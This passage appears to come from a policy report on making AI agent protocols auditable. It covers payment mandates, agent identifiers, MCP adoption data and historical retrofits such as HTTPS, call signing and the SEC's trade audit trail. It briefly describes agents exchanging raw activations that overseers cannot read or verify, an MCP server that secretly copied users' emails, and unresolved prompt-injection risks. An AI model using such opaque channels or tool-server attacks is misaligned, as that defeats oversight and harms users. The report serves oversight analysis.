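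If A disputes the €2,900 charge and its employee signed an intent mandate for €900, A can show that the purchase exceeded the limit. If the employee signed a cart mandate for €2,900, C can use it to defend the charge. Either firm may need the mandate in a dispute, so both have a reason to keep it. Industry groups have asked for similar evidence more broadly. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two coalitions want lasting logs and auditable records of delegation, so that companies can reconstruct failed transactions and assign responsibility.

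Mandates could spread without much pressure from regulators, because a bank or seller can refuse a purchase that lacks one. Once widespread, they would be hard to drop, like the audit duties that other programs check before they connect. But a mandate shows only what the buyer authorised, so an investigator would still need B's records to learn why B's agent chose April.

Many harmful actions also involve no payment. If B's agent emailed A's travel plans to the wrong person, no bank would have asked for a mandate. Ghumare notes that payment authorisation is separate from A2A, so even universal use of mandates would not create a signed record of other delegated tasks.

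### The privacy objection to agent identifiers

If every agent had one permanent identifier, investigators and everyone else could easily follow its actions. Suppose the employee also uses a personal agent that shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a recruitment site and a travel company. By combining their records, the three could infer that the employee is ill and looking for a new job. If any of them knew the employee's name, it could then link that name to the whole profile.

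One reply is that suppliers usually need to know who is answerable for an agent, and that may not be the person using it. Supplier C can deal with firm A and let A keep the employee's name in its own records. This works less well for people who run their own agents, because naming the responsible party also names the user.

Those people could use a different identifier with each supplier, as OpenID Connect already allows. The organisation that issues the identifiers could link them if a court ordered it to. But it would hold sensitive information, and suppliers might still recognise a customer by a delivery address or card number. Identifiers could also expire after each task. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or temporary, but do not answer the question.

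The conflict with oversight is limited, because investigators mainly need stable identifiers for suppliers' agents. To find other customers affected by the wrong-month error, an agency needs to know which bookings version 4.2.0 of B's agent handled, but it does not need a permanent identifier for each customer. A standard could therefore require lasting identifiers for agents that sell services to the public and allow temporary ones for customers. Tracing a customer who uses agents to commit fraud would still require help from an issuer or a bank.

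### Whether people can still read the messages

These records are more useful if a person can understand what the agents sent each other. A2A Protocol standardises how agents package a message, but they can put almost anything inside it, including text, structured data, a link to a file or raw bytes.

Plain text is easy to read but can be ambiguous. An agent might write "9/3/2027", which means 9 March in Munich and 3 September in Chicago. A structured date field would prevent this ambiguity, and a gateway could automatically compare the date with the original request. But structured data only helps with details that have a field, so an unusual instruction such as "avoid the hotel we used last year" may still need to be written in plain text.

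Agents can also agree on their own formats. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro et al., 2024) describes Agora, a system in which agents use ordinary language for rare requests. For frequent ones, they agree on a written description of a more compact format and exchange messages using simple programs. In a demonstration with 100 agents, this cost about a fifth as much as using ordinary language throughout.

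An Agora message may look meaningless by itself, but a person who has the written description can decode it. An overseer therefore needs both the message and the version of the description that the agents used. If A's gateway saved every message from B but not the description, the log could be unreadable.

In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) have models communicate without words by feeding one model's internal numbers, called activations, directly into another. They report results up to 27 percent better than exchanging text, with less than a quarter of the computation. A log of such an exchange would contain long lists of numbers with no written description of what they mean. The agents could add a summary in words, but an overseer would have no simple way to check that it matched the numbers.

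This method requires access to the internals of both models, so for now it suits agents run by one operator better than agents from separate firms. A2A's opacity hides B's work from A, but it also makes it harder for the two firms' agents to communicate this way. They could still do so if both firms agreed, because A2A could carry the numbers as raw bytes.

While most agents still use text, A can insist on messages that people can read. Every Agent Card must list the kinds of content its agent accepts and returns, so A can avoid agents that offer no readable format, and its gateway can block messages it cannot decode. A loses little by this policy today, but if the best travel agents moved to a faster format that people could not read, A would have to choose between better service and a readable log.

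## How fast agent protocols change after release

MCP's maintainers can add a missing safeguard to the specification within a few months, but the safeguard takes longer to reach the programs that agents already use. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, checked a sample of public servers three months after the July 2026 revision. About four in five of the servers whose version they could determine still accepted only older versions, which lack the new headers.

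### Four ways to add a safeguard

If MCP's maintainers wanted every tool call to carry a trace identifier, which is now each developer's choice, they could require it in the core specification, offer it as an extension, turn it on by default in the official software development kits, or test the kits for it.

A core change to Model Context Protocol begins as a written proposal, which a working group must sponsor before formal review. If the core maintainers accept the proposal, its author adds the exact wording and completes a working implementation. The time this takes varies a lot. The proposal to remove the handshake dates from June 2025, and the one to deprecate Logging dates from April 2026. Both changes took effect in the July 2026 revision, the first after 13 months and the second after less than four.

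A core requirement is the strongest option because the program at the other end can enforce it. But it would apply only to programs that use the new version. A server that follows the November 2025 version can ignore a later rule and still comply with its own version. Wang and colleagues note that MCP sets no date for retiring old versions.

The maintainers of a Model Context Protocol extension can update it without waiting for the protocol's next revision or for review by the core maintainers. However, software development kits don't have to support extensions, and a supported extension stays off until a developer turns it on. According to Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix*, a client uses an extension only if the client and the server both declare support.

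If 30 percent of clients and 30 percent of servers supported a trace extension, and they connected at random, the extension would work in 9 percent of connections. A request that passed through four programs would keep its identifier all the way less than 1 percent of the time. Firms that care about records would have a higher success rate because they would seek each other out. But the firm that an investigator most needs to trace could simply not add the extension.

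A default in a software kit affects even developers who never think about it. If a new release of the official Python kit recorded traces by default, most developers who updated would probably leave the setting on. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a similar default for the kits, alerting users when their agent connects to an unverified tool server. Developers can usually switch defaults off, and defaults don't help with servers whose developers never update the kit or wrote their own code.

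Tests can keep the kits in line with the specification. In Model Context Protocol, a core change to behavior that other programs can observe now needs a matching test before it becomes final. The maintainers also ask for a file that links each requirement and recommendation to a check or a documented exclusion. They use the same tests to rate the official kits, but they don't test the servers that companies build with those kits.

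### The twelve-month rule

For its first year and a half, MCP had no set procedure for retiring a feature. In March 2025 the maintainers added a way to send several requests in one message, then removed it in June. For more than a year, they described an early method of connecting to remote servers as deprecated without saying when they would remove it. Model Context Protocol reports that at a maintainers' meeting in March 2026, large implementers called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt".

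The policy that followed gives every feature one of three states: active, deprecated or removed. Once a revision marks a feature as deprecated, the maintainers must normally wait at least twelve months before removing it. They may leave it in place for much longer, and the Model Context Protocol project lists no removals under the policy so far. The project said when it announced the release candidate that each removal would need its own proposal, but the final policy doesn't require one.

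The maintainers can shorten the wait to ninety days for an active security risk, but only if someone has published a security advisory or documented real attacks, and only if the weakness can't be addressed without removing the feature.

The rule protects good features as well as bad ones. Because it covers required behaviour, the maintainers would have to give a year's notice before dropping the requirement that servers compare headers with bodies. A firm that builds its monitoring on a core feature therefore has some time to adapt if the maintainers retire it. Firms that relied on MCP's Logging feature now have such a period.

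Removing a feature takes it out of new revisions only. The policy lets the kits keep the feature for programs on earlier revisions, so a server on the November 2025 version could use a removed feature for as long as clients still accepted that version. Developers who neither use an official kit nor read the list of changes get no warning, because MCP messages have no field for one. MCP's maintainers also lack shared data on which features people use, and rely on what the kits' maintainers tell them.

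### Replacing the registration method

The maintainers' attempt to retire Dynamic Client Registration, the flawed procedure for registering new clients, shows how these rules work in practice. Zhou and colleagues explain that the procedure became popular because so many kinds of program connect to MCP servers that approving each one in advance would be impractical. But Bucknall and colleagues report that server developers often lacked the expertise to implement it correctly.

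The November 2025 specification kept this method only as a fallback. Under its replacement, Client ID Metadata Documents, a client publishes a description of itself at a web address, where the server looks it up.

Zhou and colleagues found flaws in 96.6 percent of a sample of only 119 servers, all chosen because they supported the old method and allowed a full test. The rate therefore doesn't show how common the problem is among MCP servers in general. Of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth for permission checks, 1,118 advertised the old method. Zhou and colleagues could not test 316 of these because of strict company access controls, and those servers may be better built than the rest.

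The flaws were also in developers' implementations of the method. A careful developer could presumably have avoided them, but a method that almost everyone in the sample got wrong is a poor choice for a standard.

The maintainers formally deprecated the old method in July 2026. They can remove it in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. That date is 20 months after they chose its replacement and 28 months after they introduced the old method. The ninety-day exception probably doesn't apply, because developers can fix the flaws without removing the method. Until developers fix them, a server that offers both methods is still exposed to the old method's flaws.

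The fallback was still reasonable, because developers can be slow to adopt a security fix that breaks too many connections. Without the fallback, a client that knew only the old method would have lost access to any server that switched completely, and its developer might have stayed on the earlier version of MCP.

### The dispute over local servers

Bucknall and colleagues also describe a proposed safeguard that never became part of the protocol. When a firm uses a tool on its own computer, the host application starts the MCP server by running a command from its settings. The official kits do not check this command before it runs. According to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026), the company OX Security raised the issue with Anthropic several times from November 2025 and published its findings in April 2026.

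OX wanted a change in the protocol or its kits. One option was to let clients start only verified servers that came with a published description, called a manifest. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reports that OX argued such a fix would have immediately protected everyone who used software built on the kits. Without it, each developer has to add a check, and some will do it badly or not at all. OX's research led to at least ten published vulnerabilities rated high or critical in products that use MCP. Only some of the products' developers had released fixes when the article appeared.

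Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP. The protocol treats an application's settings as trustworthy, so the application's developer is responsible for protecting them. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* makes a similar argument that a malicious server someone runs on their own computer can already execute any code, and the kit can't protect the computer from it.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that the proposed fix would also have broken the way every existing local server starts. Server developers would have had to publish manifests, and client developers would have had to enforce them.

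Anthropic reasonably argues that a general-purpose kit can't determine which commands a user wants to run. But that doesn't answer OX's point that when a safeguard is left to developers, some applications will lack it. Changing the choice also became more disruptive over time. In the sample that Chidambaram and colleagues collected from GitHub, 49.5 percent of MCP projects belong to a second wave of growth, and the number of new projects peaked in March 2026, so a manifest rule would have disrupted far fewer servers a year earlier.

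The maintainers had already accepted a milder safeguard. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, proposed requiring any application with one-click installation to show the user the full command and get explicit approval before running it. This changed no messages between clients and servers, and installed servers kept working. That made the safeguard easy to add after release, but also weak, because no other program can check whether the application showed the prompt. Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve a harmful command despite the warning.

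### How many servers have moved

The July 2026 revision is the first good chance to measure how quickly MCP servers adopt a major change. On 24 October 2026, the official registry had 31,326 current entries with a suitable remote address. Wang and colleagues excluded 50 that they had used in a trial and drew 1,000 of the rest at random.

They sent each server a request in the new format and an old-style handshake, then repeated both on 24 November. They used no passwords and called no tools. The replies showed which versions a server would accept from a stranger:

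| Result | 24 October | 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| Old versions only | 499 | 400 |
| Both old and new | 98 | 123 |
| New version only | 29 | 26 |
| Login required | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |

Wang and colleagues could observe the version of 626 servers in October and 549 in November. The share that accepted only old versions fell from 79.7 to 72.9 percent. Part of the fall came from servers that disappeared, including 46 old-version servers whose host had a connection failure in November. Among the 540 servers whose version they could observe on both dates, the share fell less, from 78.1 to 73.1 percent.

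Of the 422 servers that accepted only old versions in October and were still observable in November, 27 had added the new version. None had dropped the old versions. Sixteen of the 27 were under a single web domain, so one operator may have made most of these changes. Excluding that domain, 11 of 406 servers added the new version.

Some of these 27 moves may not be real. In October, 17 of the servers, including all 16 under the one domain, answered the old-style request but required a login for the new-style one, so they might already have supported the new version for customers who logged in. Among the servers that did not block the new-style request in October, 10 of 386 moved, or 2.6 percent.

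An earlier check found even less use of the new version. Wang and colleagues report that Veerendra Sunkavalli sampled 400 servers from the same registry in August, about four weeks after the revision, and could test 188 of them. Only 3 of those (1.6 percent) supported the new version. Sunkavalli drew on an earlier list of servers and, unlike Wang and colleagues, also tested for servers that give misleading replies, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 20.3 percent that Wang and colleagues found in October or the 27.1 percent they found in November.

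By October, the registry also had many new entries. Of the 991 sampled entries whose history Wang and colleagues could retrieve, 581 had first appeared after Sunkavalli's August check. Even if every older entry accepted only old versions, at least 80 of the 499 old-version servers in October must have been new to the registry. People were therefore still adding old-version servers more than a month after the new version came out, though some of these may already have been running elsewhere.

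Many servers are several versions behind. In November, 523 servers answered the old-style handshake, and 185 of them offered a version from before November 2025. Seventeen offered the original version of November 2024, which has no standard permission check.

Clients can also be slow to adopt changes. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Guo and colleagues, who found that in August 2025, five months after the release of a newer method for connecting to remote servers, only 95 of 341 MCP clients supported it.

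These results look very different from the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*, which calls the adoption of the July revision within days "unusually fast". Both can be right, because the foundation was describing cloud providers, kit maintainers and tool vendors, some of which did announce support or ship working products within days. Thousands of separate owners then had to update their own servers. Their progress matters more to an overseer, because a kit's support for the new headers doesn't help a gateway until somebody deploys it.

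The study cannot show what happens on servers that require a login. These made up about 28 percent of the sample and probably include many of the servers that handle payments or private records. Their owners may update faster because they have paid staff, or slower because they fear breaking something important.

### How long the rest might take

If a fraction f of the servers still on the old version moves off it each month, the fraction left after n months is (1 − f)ⁿ, which reaches one half when n = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − f). With f = 27/422, half of the servers would move in about 10 months, and with the stricter count of 10/386, half would move in about 26 months.

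At these rates, many servers would still accept only old versions in July 2027, the earliest the maintainers can remove the old registration method. From 72.9 percent in November 2026, the share would fall to about 43 percent at the faster rate and 59 percent at the slower one. These estimates assume that no new servers appear, which is false, and that servers that require a login behave like the rest.

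These figures are only illustrations, because two measurements aren't enough to establish a curve. Many of the servers share an operator, and when Wang and colleagues allowed for this, they found a plausible range of 1.6 to 16.4 percent a month for the faster rate, which implies a halving time of about 4 to 43 months. By the same method, the overall rise in servers that accept the new version was small enough that it could be due to chance.

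The rate may also change abruptly. Wang and colleagues compare MCP with QUIC, a newer method of carrying web traffic. Large QUIC operators changed their settings almost everywhere at once, while people who ran their own servers took years. Some outdated draft versions lasted for up to four years. MCP could easily follow the same pattern. A hosting company that updates its platform might move hundreds of servers in a day, while many unmaintained servers stay on the old version. Wang and colleagues plan a third check for about 24 December 2026, which should show the trend more clearly.

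All 27 servers that added the new version still accepted the old one, so a client that never updates can keep sending requests without the new headers. This keeps agents connected during the transition but removes much of the pressure on those clients' developers to update.

### Whether AI makes protocols easier to leave

AI could make these transitions much faster. In 2026, engineers used AI agents to rewrite programs of several hundred thousand lines within weeks or months. MCP servers are usually far simpler. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a study of 116 official servers in which 92 percent of the tools only passed requests to an existing interface. An AI agent could probably update most such servers in an afternoon and then run the tests.

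A bolder claim is that language-model agents will undo walled gardens, services that keep their customers by making it hard to connect to rivals. An agent can read a company's documentation, write the connecting code and translate between data formats. If it can do this for any service, two firms would no longer need to share a protocol to connect, and neither MCP nor A2A would be hard to leave.

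API Evangelist (2026) discusses the suggestion that changing a tool may no longer break anything when a model is using it. The model might adapt to a change in the tool's format, as people do when a website moves a button.

Models do have some of this ability, but it can hide mistakes. API Evangelist reports that engineers see MCP tools fail silently: after a supplier renames a field or edits a description, the model does something different and no error appears. Suppose D changed `date` in its flight search from the departure day to the return day. An ordinary program would keep sending the wrong date until someone noticed. A model might read the new description and adapt, or it might guess wrongly and book a plausible trip on the wrong day, which an overseer would often find worse than a clear failure.

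The model also can't work around a mismatch in the protocol itself, because ordinary software opens the connection before the model sees any tools. If A's client supports only the new version and D's server supports only the old one, they can't connect until somebody updates one of the programs or puts a translator between them.

Such translators already exist and don't need AI. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a gateway that runs old and new versions of a server behind one address and gradually shifts traffic from the old to the new. In its example, the developer upgrades FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, often without having to change the application's own code.

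Nordic APIs warns that switching will be a large job for developers who have written a lot of code around the old sessions. These developers are probably a minority, since few of the open-source servers in the survey Alexander reported used session identifiers in their own code.

Many servers therefore already needed little engineering work to update when Wang and colleagues checked them, yet few had moved. Only three or four months had passed, and some owners may not have heard of the revision. But Nordic APIs also points out that nobody has to switch, because the old version still works for now. Making the update easier to code does little to persuade owners who have no reason to switch, and it can't help servers whose owners have forgotten about them.

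Research on other software supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 51 Python applications, which found that 49 still worked with Python 2 about eight years after Python 3 appeared. They also cite a study of programs that depended on AI models their providers later shut down. Most of the switches to another model in that study happened after the shutdown date, when requests to the old model had begun to fail.

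AI can make a safeguard cheaper to build without giving a company a reason to build it. Suppose AI cuts B's cost of adding a safeguard from €20,000 in engineers' time to €500. A more reliable way to cancel bookings would bring B €6,000 in extra business over the next few years, so B would build it at €500 but not at €20,000. Passing on a trace identifier would bring B no business and would expose it to an expected €10,000 in claims when its agents make mistakes, so B wouldn't do it even if the code were free.

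AI is therefore most likely to speed up safeguards that a firm or its customers already want. Firms would still have to be required, by law or contract, to keep records that mainly help outsiders, but such a requirement should be easier to defend because firms could no longer use cost as an excuse.

The maintainers can also improve the incentive by combining a safeguard with something server owners want. The July revision deliberately broke with earlier versions, mainly so that large services could run MCP on ordinary web infrastructure. It also added the headers that help gateways monitor calls. An owner who upgrades to save on hosting will also adopt the headers, even if they would never have done so for oversight.

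Translation by AI creates another risk for audits. If an old message doesn't record who approved a purchase, a conventional adapter can leave the field blank or reject the message, but a language model might fill in a likely name from the rest of the conversation. The result would pass an automatic check but could mislead an investigator. Overseers could require translators to mark every inferred value and keep the original message.

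AI may even increase the number of servers that use old protocol versions. A coding model trained on examples from 2025 may write a server that follows 2025 conventions unless the developer asks for the current version or the software kit defaults to it. If AI makes servers very easy to create, outdated ones could accumulate faster than their owners update them.

The companies behind the most popular host applications could quickly change this. If several of them announced a date after which their products would refuse servers that accept only old protocol versions, server owners would have a strong reason to update, and AI could do most of the updating. Some owners would still wait until their tools stopped working, so the companies would probably need to warn users beforehand and leave time for repairs.

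## How earlier networks added security and audit late

Browser makers pressured website owners to encrypt their pages by warning visitors about unencrypted ones. By the time the warnings began, the standard for encrypting web pages was well over a decade old. Telephone companies have had to add caller verification to a network already in heavy use, and US stock exchanges have had to build a common record of who traded what. These cases differ in who benefits from the safeguard. Encryption protects a website's own visitors, but good audit records may help someone sue the firm that keeps them.

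### Encrypting the web

The internet grew out of a small network of academics in the 1970s, who mostly trusted one another and thought strong security was neither feasible nor desirable. Bucknall and colleagues describe how that trust broke down. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself between machines and disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. Around the same time, Steve Bellovin published a paper pointing out that TCP/IP had no way to verify where a message came from, so an attacker could pose as a trusted computer.

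The web arrived soon afterwards with its own security gap. HTTP, which became a published standard in 1996, had no built-in encryption, so anyone on the route between a visitor and a website could read or change the traffic. Netscape, which made an early web browser, was already developing an encryption method called SSL. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes most internet standards, published a version of SSL named TLS in 1999. In 2000 it published HTTPS, which is HTTP sent through TLS.

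For years, sites used HTTPS mostly for payments, where the card industry required it. In 2017, half of the most popular sites still did not encrypt by default, and most smaller sites did not support HTTPS at all. Site owners had to buy a certificate, and even people with good technical knowledge could fail to set it up. Owners who did nothing suffered little harm, because visitors bore most of the risk.

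Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS widespread. A service called Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates through a much simpler process. Browsers started warning people about unencrypted connections. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

The free certificates reduced the cost of encrypting a site, and the warnings meant that a small shop without encryption could now lose customers who had never thought about it. The federal rule covered a tiny part of the web, so its direct effect was probably smaller. Official backing had not saved OSI, but this mandate supported a standard that browsers could already use. The three changes overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

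### Signing telephone calls

Caller ID has much the same weakness that Bellovin found in TCP/IP. Callers can spoof, or fake, the number that appears on the recipient's phone, and fraudsters do this to pose as someone the recipient trusts. The US Federal Communications Commission's proposal *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) cites an estimate that unwanted automated calls cost the American economy $13.5 billion in 2020 through fraud, nuisance and wasted time.

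The IETF published a method for signing calls in 2018, sixteen years after the standard for setting up calls over the internet. Industry groups wrote detailed rules for using it, and the combined system is called STIR/SHAKEN. In December 2019, Congress passed a law that required phone companies to use it on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021, though the FCC gave many smaller companies until 2022 or 2023.

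A signed call works as follows:

1. The caller's phone company grades what it knows. An A means that it knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means that it knows the customer but has not verified the number. Calls that it can vouch for in neither way, such as those arriving from abroad, get a C.
2. The company signs the number and the grade with a private key, and attaches them to the message that sets up the call.
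3. Each company along the route passes the signed information on.
4. The recipient's company checks the signature with the matching public key. It can then use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

In the Munich booking, C's payment tool could use something similar: a signed statement from B about whose money B's agent was spending and how B knew.

Older telephone equipment has no place for the signature and drops it, so a single old connection can remove the signature even if the rest of the route is modern. TransNexus, a company that sells call-signing software, reports that 49 percent of calls arrived signed in October 2024 and 38 percent in September 2025. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) gives 44.5 percent. These figures come from one vendor and may not represent every network, but they do not look like steady progress towards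 full coverage.

A phone network can lose most of its call signatures even when most of its connections preserve them. Suppose phone companies signed every call at the start, and each call then crossed three connections between companies. If 38 percent of calls arrived signed, about 72 percent of the connections must have preserved the signature, because 0.724³ ≈ 0.38. Trace identifiers passed between agents are just as fragile, since a server or adapter can drop them the way an old telephone switch drops a signature.

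Some of these losses may be deliberate. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a further proposal, cites groups that accuse scammers of choosing old connections to strip out the signatures. Other companies may pick the cheapest route. In 2020 the FCC declined to stop companies from using an old connection when a modern one was available, because it did not want to interfere with routing so early in the rollout. In May 2026 it proposed to ban the practice.

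The FCC also proposed that companies that relay or receive calls should block unsigned ones arriving over modern connections, except emergency calls and calls from abroad. This would enforce the requirement the way C's payment tool would by refusing requests without a trace identifier. But the FCC would still let unsigned calls through from older networks, and it asked whether its ban on removing signatures would push dishonest companies to send all their calls over older connections.

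Congress created the exemption for old equipment by telling the FCC to delay the requirement until a method for older networks was reasonably available. Engineers have since developed three such methods. One puts the signature into the older signalling, and the other two send it separately over the internet to a server, where the next company can collect it. In April 2025 the FCC proposed to end the exemption and make companies either upgrade or adopt such a method. NCTA, a trade association, had earlier objected that a safeguard for old networks would remove a reason to replace them. MCP's maintainers face a similar choice between making old versions safer and encouraging people to stop using them.

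Even a signature that arrives intact may be misleading. The technical standard lets each phone company decide what counts as a customer's right to use a number, and the FCC thinks some companies interpret this too loosely. It found that one of them, Lingo Telecom, had given a customer's calls the top grade simply because the customer vouched for itself. Other companies sign calls for resellers and don't know who the final customer is, much as C may know B without knowing anything about A's employee.

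The signatures are useful even when the grades are bad. ZipDX, a telecom company, told the FCC that when investigators traced suspect calls to their source, the originating company had signed about 65 percent of them. The signatures had not stopped those calls, but they gave investigators a company to question.

STIR/SHAKEN spread faster than HTTPS because the law set a deadline. It is also a closer parallel to audit than HTTPS is, since the caller's phone company pays to sign a call while the person who answers gets most of the benefit. A company that profits from illegal calls may prefer not to sign them.

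### Recording every trade

US regulators could investigate stock trades long before they had a common record of them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that for decades brokers answered questions about trades on blue paper forms. These "blue sheets" became electronic in the late 1980s. Regulatory proceedings later forced some markets to build audit trails. The body that oversaw brokers on the Nasdaq market had to build one under a settlement with the SEC in 1996, and a group of options exchanges had to do the same in 2000.

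These systems recorded different parts of the market in different formats. To follow an order from one exchange to another, investigators had to convert the records and match them on fields the systems shared, and sometimes there were no suitable fields. The SEC calls the process cumbersome, time-consuming and prone to error. The investigator of the Munich booking would have the same trouble if A, B and C kept separate records without a shared identifier.

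In May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in a market where automated traders bought and sold very quickly. According to GRIP's *CAT might not have nine lives*, this "flash crash" temporarily wiped out about a trillion dollars in market value and prompted the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC published its proposal for the CAT on 26 May, so staff had probably begun work before the crash made the need for it hard to dispute.

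Progress after that was slow:

- 2012: The SEC orders the exchanges and the brokers' regulator to design and run the system together.
- 2016: The SEC approves their plan.
- 2020: The SEC allows brokers to start reporting in five phases.
- 2021: The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers, retires the older trail that began with the Nasdaq settlement.
- July 2024: The exchanges and FINRA tell the SEC that the CAT is fully in place, 14 years after the proposal.

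In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to cost about $55.8 million a year. The 2025 budget was over $248 million, more than four times as much. One reason was trading volume, which has produced far more than the 58 billion records a day that the plan assumed. Katten, a law firm, puts construction spending at more than $500 million, and described the system as incomplete a year after its operators had declared it finished.

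The fiercest legal dispute has been over who should pay. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that let the exchanges pass the whole cost to brokers and their customers. The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged it. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court struck down the plan in July 2025 but left the system intact. The SEC then adopted a two-year arrangement in which the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the charge on a trade, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. Both challengers have since gone back to the court over a later order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports them in *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*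 (Berry and Coleman, 2026).

Opponents also object to the scale of the surveillance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty* calls the CAT one of the most intrusive surveillance programmes in finance because it tracks every quote, order and trade. PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups* reports that investment trade groups have warned of "Orwellian" threats to privacy. These concerns are reasonable because the database covers millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

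The SEC has given way on much of this. In 2020 it dropped the original plan's requirement for social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In 2025 it dropped the names, addresses and birth years of American customers, and in January 2026 it let the exchanges delete such details from older records. Investigators who need to know who placed an order still rely partly on the electronic blue sheets of the 1980s. The CAT can therefore show a sequence of orders across the whole market without naming the person behind them, which protects privacy but adds a step to each investigation. A public log of agents' actions could work similarly, with customers' names kept elsewhere.

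RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) describes March 2026 changes that also let the exchanges delete CAT data more than three years old and process new data more slowly. The SEC expected these changes to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. The CAT might then have no record of a fraud discovered four years after it happened.

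The CAT is still running, but in November 2026 the SEC proposed to take it over from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that Congress would fund the system, that firms would send much the same data directly to the SEC, and that the public can comment until 25 January 2027. Public funding would settle the dispute between exchanges and brokers, but a future Congress could weaken the system just by cutting its budget.

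Opponents have so far won changes to the CAT but have not shut it down, partly because regulators now depend on it. Since the older trail was retired, they have had no other way to follow individual orders across markets. FINRA (2026) defends a consolidated trail as essential to market oversight. Even SIFMA, a securities industry group, does not call for shutting the system down. Its *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* attacks the system's privacy risks and cost overruns but proposes that the SEC own it. Lock-in has protected the CAT's existence more than the contents of its records or how long they are kept.

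### IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI

Bucknall and colleagues also examine three slower and less visible changes to the internet. Their adoption figures are from October 2026.

| Retrofit | What it adds | Current adoption | What slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | A successor to the internet's original addressing system | About 50% of users | It is incompatible with the old system, so early adopters faced high costs |
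| DNSSEC | Signatures on the directory that turns domain names into addresses | Below 10% | Each adopter gains little until others join |
| RPKI | A check on which networks may announce routes to particular addresses | About 50% coverage | Problems of organisation and coordination |

IPv6 has been a standard since 1998 and DNSSEC since 2005, so both have had plenty of time to be adopted. IPv6 is a weaker comparison for security because its main purpose is to provide more addresses, but it does show how much compatibility matters. MCP servers that accept both old and new versions of the protocol avoid the incompatibility that slowed IPv6's adoption.

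### What this implies for agent protocols

Bucknall and colleagues infer from these cases that MCP could build up a security deficit that becomes harder to fix as the protocol spreads. Their argument rests on network effects and the disadvantage of moving first, and the slow adoption of MCP's July 2026 version is consistent with it.

They go too far in treating the internet's difficulties as a lower bound on what agent protocols could face. Phone companies had to replace or work around physical equipment, whereas the owner of a typical MCP server can update a software development kit, perhaps with an AI agent doing most of the work. Millions of site owners had to adopt HTTPS, and the decisive pressure came partly from a handful of browser makers. The developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot have a comparable position among AI agents, so they could apply the same pressure.

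MCP servers multiplied so quickly that the protocol's designers had far less time than the internet's designers did to correct mistakes before others built on them. But because the servers are new, they should also be easier to change. Many of the people who wrote them still work on them, and few of the servers depend on discontinued equipment.

For audit, however, the internet cases may be too encouraging. Security partly rewards the firm that adopts it. A shop that encrypts its payment page protects its customers' card numbers and avoids some fraud. Firm B gets no such reward for a record proving that its agent changed March to April. Each of the measures that helped HTTPS would therefore work differently for B:

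- Free tools would make the records cheaper, but B's main worry is the claims that might follow from them.
- A warning could tell A that B's agent does not support tracing. It could not tell A whether B keeps honest records of what happened after the request arrived.
- A mandate could make B keep the records, provided that someone checked them.

The telephone and trading cases are better guides here, and both relied on legal orders. The vendors that could change defaults for everyone may also be less helpful with audit than browser makers were with encryption. A browser maker lost little by warning people about someone else's website. A company that sells AI agents might hesitate to demand complete records, since some would document its own agents' mistakes. It could insist on encryption or identity checks much sooner than on evidence that customers could use in court.

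Legal orders may also be harder to apply to agents. The SEC could give instructions to a few dozen exchanges and associations that needed its approval to operate, and it still took 14 years. MCP's servers have thousands of owners in many countries, and most don't need permission to publish a tool. Telephone regulators have faced a similar problem with calls from abroad, which US companies must let in without knowing much about the caller. A mandate for agents would probably have to start with firms that regulators already supervise, such as banks, and reach other firms when the banks refused to deal with agents that lacked the required records.

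Some weaknesses of agents have no ready fix that could be added later. HTTPS was complete in 2000 and only had to be adopted, but Bucknall and colleagues note that nobody has a robust defence against hostile text that misleads a model. They also mention an attack that a secure protocol would not have stopped, in which an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark behaved well for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. Encryption protects data in transit, but here the server itself was sending the emails to the attacker. Models also change every few months, which could create new weaknesses or remove old ones without any change to the protocol.

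The comparison with earlier networks also calls for caution because the retrofits that researchers write about are the ones that went badly, since a change that everyone adopted within a year leaves little to explain. Nobody has counted how many retrofits were quick or slow, but invented numbers can show the effect. Suppose that 80 of 100 retrofits were quick and 20 took more than a decade. If researchers studied four of the quick ones and ten of the slow ones, 71 percent of the studied cases would be slow, compared with 20 percent of all retrofits.

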